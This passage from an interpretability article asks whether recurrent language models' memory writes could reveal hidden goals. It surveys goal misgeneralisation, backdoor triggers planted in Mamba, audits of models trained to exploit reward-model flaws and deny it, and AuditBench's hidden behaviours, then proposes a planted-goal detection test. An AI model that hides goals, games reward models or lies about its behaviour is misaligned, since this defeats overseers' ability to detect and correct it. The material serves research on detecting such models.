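$$w = \frac{\text{covariance with the target}}{\text{variance} + \text{penalty}}$$

Without a penalty, a probe can give the most weight to a direction that barely varies. Suppose one direction has a variance of 4 and a covariance of 1, and another has a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001. Their weights are 0.25 and 10 without a penalty, but 0.24 and 0.01 with a penalty of 0.1. Emneby and colleagues had to choose the penalty by testing interventions, because the most accurate probe was the least useful. The same problem could affect probes of a recurrent state, where some rows are much larger than others.

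### What some recurrences cannot track

A variable may be missing from the state because the write rule can't keep it up to date. Shuffling cups is a standard example. Suppose two rows of a state contain 5 and 2, and the next token is an instruction to swap them. In DeltaNet, a key of $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$ picks out the difference between the rows. If the model adds no new content, the update multiplies this difference by $1-\beta$:

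| $\beta$ | First row | Second row | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.25 | 2.75 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | −3 |

Swapping two stored numbers reverses the sign of their difference. With $\beta$ between 0 and 1, DeltaNet can only shrink or remove the difference. Writing new content doesn't help, because the layer computes that content from the current token, which encodes the swap instruction but not the 5 or the 2. Mamba can't make the swap this way either, since it never mixes one number in its state with another.

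Theorists have shown that such recurrences, with limited depth and precision, can't track an arbitrarily long series of shuffles. The simplest remedy for DeltaNet is to let $\beta$ reach 2, as Grazzi and colleagues proposed in 2025, so that one write can swap two cups. Moving three cups in a circle takes two swaps, so some designs make several writes per token.

*Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) tested the wider range on Python sessions that shuffle five variables and occasionally print some of their values. The models had 280 million parameters and were trained on sessions of up to 64 commands. Only the DeltaNet with the wider range learned the task reliably, and it also worked on longer sessions. Ordinary DeltaNet and a transformer did not learn it.

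In the successful model, a single head in layer 12 consistently set $\beta$ close to 2. When Siems and colleagues restricted $\beta$ in that head to between 0 and 1, the model could no longer track the variables. Restricting any other head in the layer did not affect accuracy. In this case, the write gate showed where the model tracked its context, and the intervention confirmed it.

Tracking an uncertain state is harder. Suppose a program swaps two variables only if a coin lands heads, and a later printout rules out some possibilities. Updating the belief then requires the division in the formula above, but a linear recurrence can't divide by a quantity that depends on its own state. Without that division, the stored numbers halve each time a printout rules out half of the remaining probability, so after 20 printouts they are about a millionth of their original size. Their proportions stay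 correct until rounding errors become too large, but a probe trained on earlier states could fail before then.

Siems and colleagues showed this only for two natural ways of storing a belief. Rescaling the state after each update would solve the problem but make the recurrence nonlinear. Printing out the full state also solves it, because the model can restart from the printout. *Kalman Linear Attention* (2026) instead uses a write rule that explicitly tracks uncertainty.

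An investigator who can't find a variable should therefore check whether the model could have tracked it. If a probe can't find the order of the cups in an ordinary DeltaNet after 500 swaps, and the model also answers wrongly, there is no reason to suspect that the order is hidden somewhere in it. If the model answers correctly, the information must be somewhere, perhaps in a form the probe can't read. In a hybrid model, it may be in attention.

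### From small agents to language models

The Sokoban agent is unusually easy to study because it has only about 1.3 million parameters and its memory has a place for every square of the board. The 128-by-128 grids in a language model's memory don't correspond to parts of a conversation in this way. The DRC's gates also depend on its previous output, so a stored plan can directly influence how the same layer extends it. The gates in a Gated DeltaNet layer can't use the layer's own state like this, so the model would have to extend a plan over several layers, or through tokens that it writes and reads back. If a language model writes out its plan, its state may contain only a record of that text.

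Findings about beliefs have carried over better. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six language models long strings of letters generated by 40 hidden processes, most of them designed for the study. Linear probes decoded the correct beliefs with peak $R^2$ values between 0.83 and 0.99. Replacing the belief at the last ten tokens shifted the prediction towards what the new belief implied, while inserting random beliefs did not. To make these edits, they fitted a map from beliefs to activity rather than from activity to beliefs, which avoids inflating the directions with very little activity that distort ordinary probes.

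Two of the six models were from the hybrid Qwen3.5 family, but Balcells and colleagues read and edited the residual stream (the running total that passes from layer to layer) rather than the recurrent state. Attention could have rebuilt the belief from earlier letters at every token. Editing a belief also changes the next-letter prediction it implies, so it remains unclear whether the models use the rest of the belief for later predictions.

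Two further studies suggest caution about probes in language models. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026), injecting a different belief changed a model's recommendations, but in the upper layers the belief could be read and yet not used to steer the model. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) examined Llama 3.2's activity as the average of a series of numbers jumped from 300 to 700. The activity reflected the change, but the beliefs may lie on a curved surface that a linear probe describes poorly.

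A test closer to the Sokoban work would have a hybrid model play a grid game in text. Researchers could add filler tokens before each move, much like making the Sokoban agent wait, and check whether later moves become easier to predict from the recurrent states. They would need to repeat the test with the attention layers blocked from reading the filler tokens, since the model could otherwise store its growing plan in those tokens and read it through attention.

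## Whether memory writes could reveal a hidden goal

The Sokoban agent's plans were readable because the agent had to carry them from one move to the next. A hidden goal might leave similar traces. Suppose Maya plans her trips with a recurrent model that tends to steer business travellers towards one airline, and its developers don't know about this tendency. Early in a long conversation, Maya mentions that her employer pays for her flights. An ordinary assistant could let this detail fade, but this one needs it until she asks about flights. If the detail stayed in the model's state for thousands of tokens while similar details faded, an investigator might look for the reason.

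A model with a fixed-size memory cannot store everything, so it has to favor some information over the rest. If the model has a goal, it should keep what helps it achieve that goal, which makes what it keeps evidence of the goal. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) formalises the claim that a goal shapes what is kept. Its agent sorts possible histories into groups and chooses its actions according to the group it seems to be in. The goal sets the boundaries between groups, so agents with different goals can sort the same history differently, and each ignores information irrelevant to its own goal.

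Each step is weaker than it looks. As Lindqvist and Orvieto's results suggest, a model may have room to spare for details that serve no purpose, and it may never have learned to keep what its goal makes useful. The last step reasons backwards from an effect to a cause. If $G$ means that the model has the goal and $W$ means that it kept the detail, then:

$$\frac{P(G\mid W)}{P(\text{not }G\mid W)}=\frac{P(W\mid G)}{P(W\mid\text{not }G)}\times\frac{P(G)}{P(\text{not }G)}$$

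Suppose 1% of models have the hidden goal, and those models are three times as likely as the others to keep the detail in memory. Finding that a model kept it then raises the probability that it has the goal to only about 3%.

### A goal that never enters the state

An assistant that recommends the same airline to everyone doesn't need to remember who pays, because its weights can make it recommend that airline whenever flights come up.

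*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports unintended goals in agents with no memory. The agents were feedforward networks, which carry nothing from one step to the next, trained to play video games. In one game, the agent was rewarded for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still dodged obstacles competently, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one its training rewarded.

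Even if a goal is stored in a model's weights and never written to memory, it can affect what the model writes about other things. An assistant that promotes one airline to everyone would do so more effectively if it remembered that a particular user had already rejected that airline. An investigator might then infer the goal from such details without finding the goal itself. This only works for goals that a model pursues over several steps and adapts to circumstances, and not for a goal like "run to the right", which doesn't require the model to remember such details.

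### Tracking a cue without valuing it

Different goals can also require the same memory writes, which could mislead an investigator. For example, an agent with an LSTM memory moved through a simulated 3D world and got a reward for visiting coloured spheres in the correct order, which it wasn't told. During training, an expert bot walked the correct route for part of the time and then disappeared. The agent learned to follow the bot, remember the route and repeat it alone.

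In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) tested the agent with a different bot that visited the spheres in a bad order. The agent kept following this bot, even though its input included the penalties it received, and scored far worse than an agent that moved at random. The agent behaved as if its goal was to follow the bot.

The team that built the agent had examined its memory in *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (Cultural General Intelligence Team, 2022). One neuron indicated whether the expert was present. Another was active while the agent was inside a sphere, whether or not the visit earned a reward. The first neuron does not confirm that the agent valued following the expert, because an agent that cared only about reward would also need to track the expert to learn the correct order. The team had also trained the agent's memory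 to predict the expert's position, and concluded that this training was at least partly responsible for the neuron.

Researchers could distinguish the two goals in situations where each requires different memories. An agent that pursues reward should remember that following this bot has led to penalties, whereas an agent whose goal is to follow doesn't need that information. The agent's behaviour shows that it didn't act on any such memory, but a probe could test whether it had one.

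Tests of this kind depend on someone thinking of the relevant alternative goals. Langosco and colleagues needed extra experiments to show that their agent was aiming to move right rather than to reach the wall at the end of the level. They also trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned to pursue the colour more than the shape, although the two had always gone together in training.

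### What prediction alone would keep

Language models are first trained to predict text, which encourages them to keep any information that helps predict later words. If Maya's employer is paying, the conversation is more likely to mention receipts and business class. A model that doesn't favor any airline could therefore also keep the fact that her employer is paying.

Researchers can partly answer this objection by comparing the model with an earlier version of itself. If both versions learned to predict the same text, any difference in what they keep must come from later training. But later training can change a model's memory for harmless reasons. A good travel assistant should remember who is paying, even if a general-purpose model would not.

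Training on rewards can shape what a recurrent state contains. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained recurrent agents, including some built on Mamba, on mazes and video games. The agents had several attempts at each task and kept their memory between attempts. Once an agent had worked out a task, its state followed a repeating loop, and tasks that called for similar behaviour produced loops of similar shape. This is evidence that the state reflects what an agent is doing. To infer a goal, researchers would instead need to compare agents that have different goals but are doing the same task.

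### Reading the goal again

A hybrid model may not need to carry a goal in its recurrent state, because it also has attention. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen-2.5-Coder, a transformer with 32 billion parameters, as it wrote programs. Each prompt listed two to four sub-tasks, such as checking a list of words for palindromes. They could get the model to describe the next sub-task from the output of 122 attention heads, before it had written any of that sub-task's code. The descriptions were right about 60% of the time at the end of the previous line, and more than 90% of the time three tokens before the code began. Inserting the same output while the model was writing in another programming language usually triggered the same operation.

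They propose that the model keeps rereading the prompt, compares it with the code so far and works out what remains, rather than carrying the sub-task forward. They could redirect the model to a different sub-task by changing what these heads read from the prompt partway through the current one.

These goals were instructions in the prompt. A model can't reread a hidden goal that no text mentions, but a hybrid can reread the condition that triggers it, because attention still has an entry for "my employer pays". The swaps proposed earlier for Maya's notebook could show whether the recurrent states or the attention entries carry the condition. If the attention entries carry it, the argument from scarce memory no longer applies, because ordinary attention keeps every token whatever the model's goals.

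### Goals that depend on an earlier cue

The argument is strongest for a purely recurrent model whose goal depends on something it read earlier. Suppose two conversations differ only in whether Maya or her employer pays, and both continue with the same 1,000 tokens and a question about flights. By then, the short convolutions no longer contain the words that differed. If the model recommends different airlines, the difference must have passed through its recurrent state. The state must therefore carry information about who pays, though an investigator may not recognise what the model uses it for.

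In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) planted a conditional behaviour of this kind in Mamba. They fine-tuned eleven versions of a 2.8-billion-parameter model, each on a different task with two possible answers, to answer correctly if the prompt contained "Alice" and wrongly if it contained "Bob". Probes trained only on "Alice" prompts could still recover the correct answer from "Bob" prompts, even on harder questions, with an AUROC above 0.7 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

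These probes read the residual stream, so they did not show how the recurrent state carried the name. In other experiments, Paulo and colleagues edited the recurrent state by adding the average difference between states from examples with and without a behaviour. This made the behaviour more or less likely. But they knew the trigger and the correct answers in advance, and an investigator looking for a hidden goal would not know them.

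Less explicit conditions are harder to detect. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) compares ways to flag inputs that activate a planted behaviour in language models. With a simple trigger, all the methods had an AUROC above 0.94 once the model had learned the behaviour well. Methods that look for unusual internal activity did less well when the model had to infer the user's job from context, and when its training had penalised any visible difference between triggered and normal activity.

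Finding the condition may not reveal what produces the behaviour either. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports that, in models that switch language after a trigger phrase, the features that detect the trigger are separate from those that control the language. Similarly, one part of a recurrent state might record that Maya's employer pays while something else turns that fact into a recommendation.

### Decoding a secret choice from the brain

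The closest human precedent is an experiment in *Reading Hidden Intentions in the Human Brain* (Haynes, Sakai and colleagues, 2007). Eight people secretly chose whether to add or subtract two numbers, then held that intention for 2.7 to 10.8 seconds before the numbers appeared. Afterwards, they picked an answer from four options, which revealed their choice. A classifier used fMRI activity in the medial prefrontal cortex during the delay to identify the intended operation with 71% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The answers appeared in random positions, so the classifier could not have been detecting a planned hand movement.

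The 71% is the classifier's accuracy on patterns that each summarise about 16 trials, not on individual choices. Haynes and colleagues combined the trials in each scanning run into one pattern for addition and one for subtraction, then trained the classifier on seven runs and tested it on the eighth. The figure is also the highest from a search across the prefrontal cortex, so it may be somewhat inflated. Once people began calculating, activity in that region no longer revealed the operation, but activity in another region further back did. An investigator who examines the right region at the wrong time could therefore miss a goal.

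This is far from discovering an unknown goal, because the classifier chose between two options and had learned from labelled examples of both from the same person. In Live Science's *Scientists Can Know Your Intentions*, Haynes cautioned that the method could not lead to a general mind-reading device, because researchers must first observe people having the kinds of thought they want to detect. Later work has extended the method. *Motor Intentions Decoded from fMRI Signals*, for example, reports decoding the type of movement that people are about to imagine. The classifiers in this later work still choose between known options.

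### Audits of models with planted goals

Auditors of language models have attempted the harder task of finding a goal without being told what it is. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, the automated graders that developers use in training, and to hide this. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found its objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a later attempt by an automated investigator that could chat with the model, search data and use interpretability tools. It solved the same problem 13% of the time, or 42% when many copies pooled their findings.

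The architecture of Anthropic's model is not public, but *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta et al., 2025) repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B, a transformer. Training began with invented documents about dozens of supposed flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to responses that recommend films. Further training rewarded the model for exploiting most of these flaws, and then for denying that it did. The model also exploited five flaws that the later training had left out, which suggests it had learned a general goal rather than a set of separate habits.

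Automated questioning almost never got the model to confess. However, one feature of a sparse autoencoder was active both where the model exploited a flaw, for example by giving needless decimal places, and on the documents describing the flaws. An auditor would hope to find such a feature, but might not have recognised its importance without knowing the goal, because in the original Llama it responds mainly to technical text, including chemistry.

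Sheshadri and colleagues' *AuditBench* covers a wider range of behaviours. It has 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and further versions of Qwen 3 14B, another transformer. In the main tests on Llama, an automated investigator had ten guesses about each model. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone. The most successful additional tool, which wrote many fragments of text for the model to complete, raised this to 58.0%.

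Tools that read or changed internal activity were less useful. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but the investigator did slightly worse with them than with chat alone on models trained more effectively not to confess. Editing activity to make models more honest reduced success to 22.3% overall, partly because the edited models often admitted to faults they didn't have.

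One hidden behaviour, similar to the airline example, was that the model gave only positive feedback to users who worked at Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. None of the tools that read or changed internal activity helped find it. A tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation found it in 14 or 15 out of 16 attempts, depending on how the model had been trained, because the invented users often said they worked at Anthropic. Several of the unsuccessful tools examined activity on 50 generic prompts, which probably didn't mention Anthropic. A search of a recurrent state would fail in the same way if the text never included the condition that triggers the behaviour.

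None of these audits examined a recurrent state. The hidden behaviours also came from narrow, deliberate fine-tuning, which may make them easier to find than goals that emerge gradually in ordinary training.

### A planted-goal test

A fair test of memory writes would use a purely recurrent model and a goal that depends on an earlier cue, because the method is most likely to work in that case. Researchers would train three versions of the model from the same starting point, on conversations that are as similar as possible, and repeat this with many different cues and goals.

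| Version | Use of "my employer pays" | Difference left after 1,000 tokens | Expected effect of removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted goal | Recommends one airline | 40% | Recommendations return to normal |
| Harmless use | Fills in an expense form | 40% | The form is wrong, but recommendations stay the same |
| No special use | None | 5% | Little changes |

The third column compares two conversations that differ only in who pays:

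$$R=\frac{\lVert S^{\text{employer}}_{1000}-S^{\text{Maya}}_{1000}\rVert}{\lVert S^{\text{employer}}_{10}-S^{\text{Maya}}_{10}\rVert}$$

Here $S_{10}$ and $S_{1000}$ are the states 10 and 1,000 tokens after the phrase. In this example, $R$ distinguishes the version with no special use from the other two, but it can't distinguish the planted goal from the harmless use. Without the harmless version, researchers could therefore mistake a detector of useful cues for a detector of hidden goals.

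Analysts would receive unlabeled models and would not know the cues, the goals or how many models had a hidden goal. Two teams would have a chat interface and the same amount of time, but only the first would also have the recurrent states and the writes. Each team would record which models it suspected and what goal it thought each one had. If the first team did no better than the second, the writes would have added nothing useful.

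The analysts would then test their explanations by removing the suspected cue from the state just before the question about flights and, as a control, removing random content instead. They should also insert the cue into a conversation where Maya pays for herself and check whether the airline recommendations appear.

Removing the goal may require editing many heads and layers together. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* describes an agent in a grid world whose position and destination could be read from its internal activity. Yet replacing activity in one layer at a time did not change the agent's chosen action in any of 456 attempts. Timing also matters because the states of Li and Wu's recurrent agents soon returned to their usual loops after a disturbance. Even a successful removal would stop the behaviour only in that conversation,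 because the disposition to favour the airline would remain in the weights.

If the analysts succeeded, the next step would be to test hybrids and models with a constant goal, which are harder cases. If the analysts failed even when the state had to carry the condition, there would be little reason to expect them to succeed on those.

### Why false alarms matter

A method that looks accurate in such an experiment could still be misleading in practice, where hidden goals may be rare. Suppose 1% of models have one, and the method detects 90% of these but also flags 5% of ordinary models. Out of 10,000 models, the results would be:

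| | Hidden goal | No hidden goal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |

Only 90 of the 585 flagged models have a hidden goal, so a flag is correct about 15% of the time. In an experiment where half the models had planted goals, the same method's flags would be correct about 95% of the time.

A second test helps only if it makes different mistakes. If it had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, a model that failed both tests would have a hidden goal about 77% of the time. But if both tests look for long-lasting memories, a travel assistant that has harmless reasons to remember who pays could fail both.

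Researchers also need many ordinary models to measure the false alarm rate. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) tests a method for finding planted triggers in the changes fine-tuning makes to a model's weights. Its first version flagged 2 of 6 clean models. After a correction for the overall size of the changes, it flagged none of the 6 and still detected all 50 models with triggers in that run. But even a method with a false alarm rate of 39% would flag none of 6 clean models about 5% of the time.

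If 1% of models have hidden goals and a test detects 90% of them, its false alarm rate must be below about 0.9% for a positive result to be right more often than not. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is that low, researchers would have to test about 330 models without hidden goals and get no false alarms.
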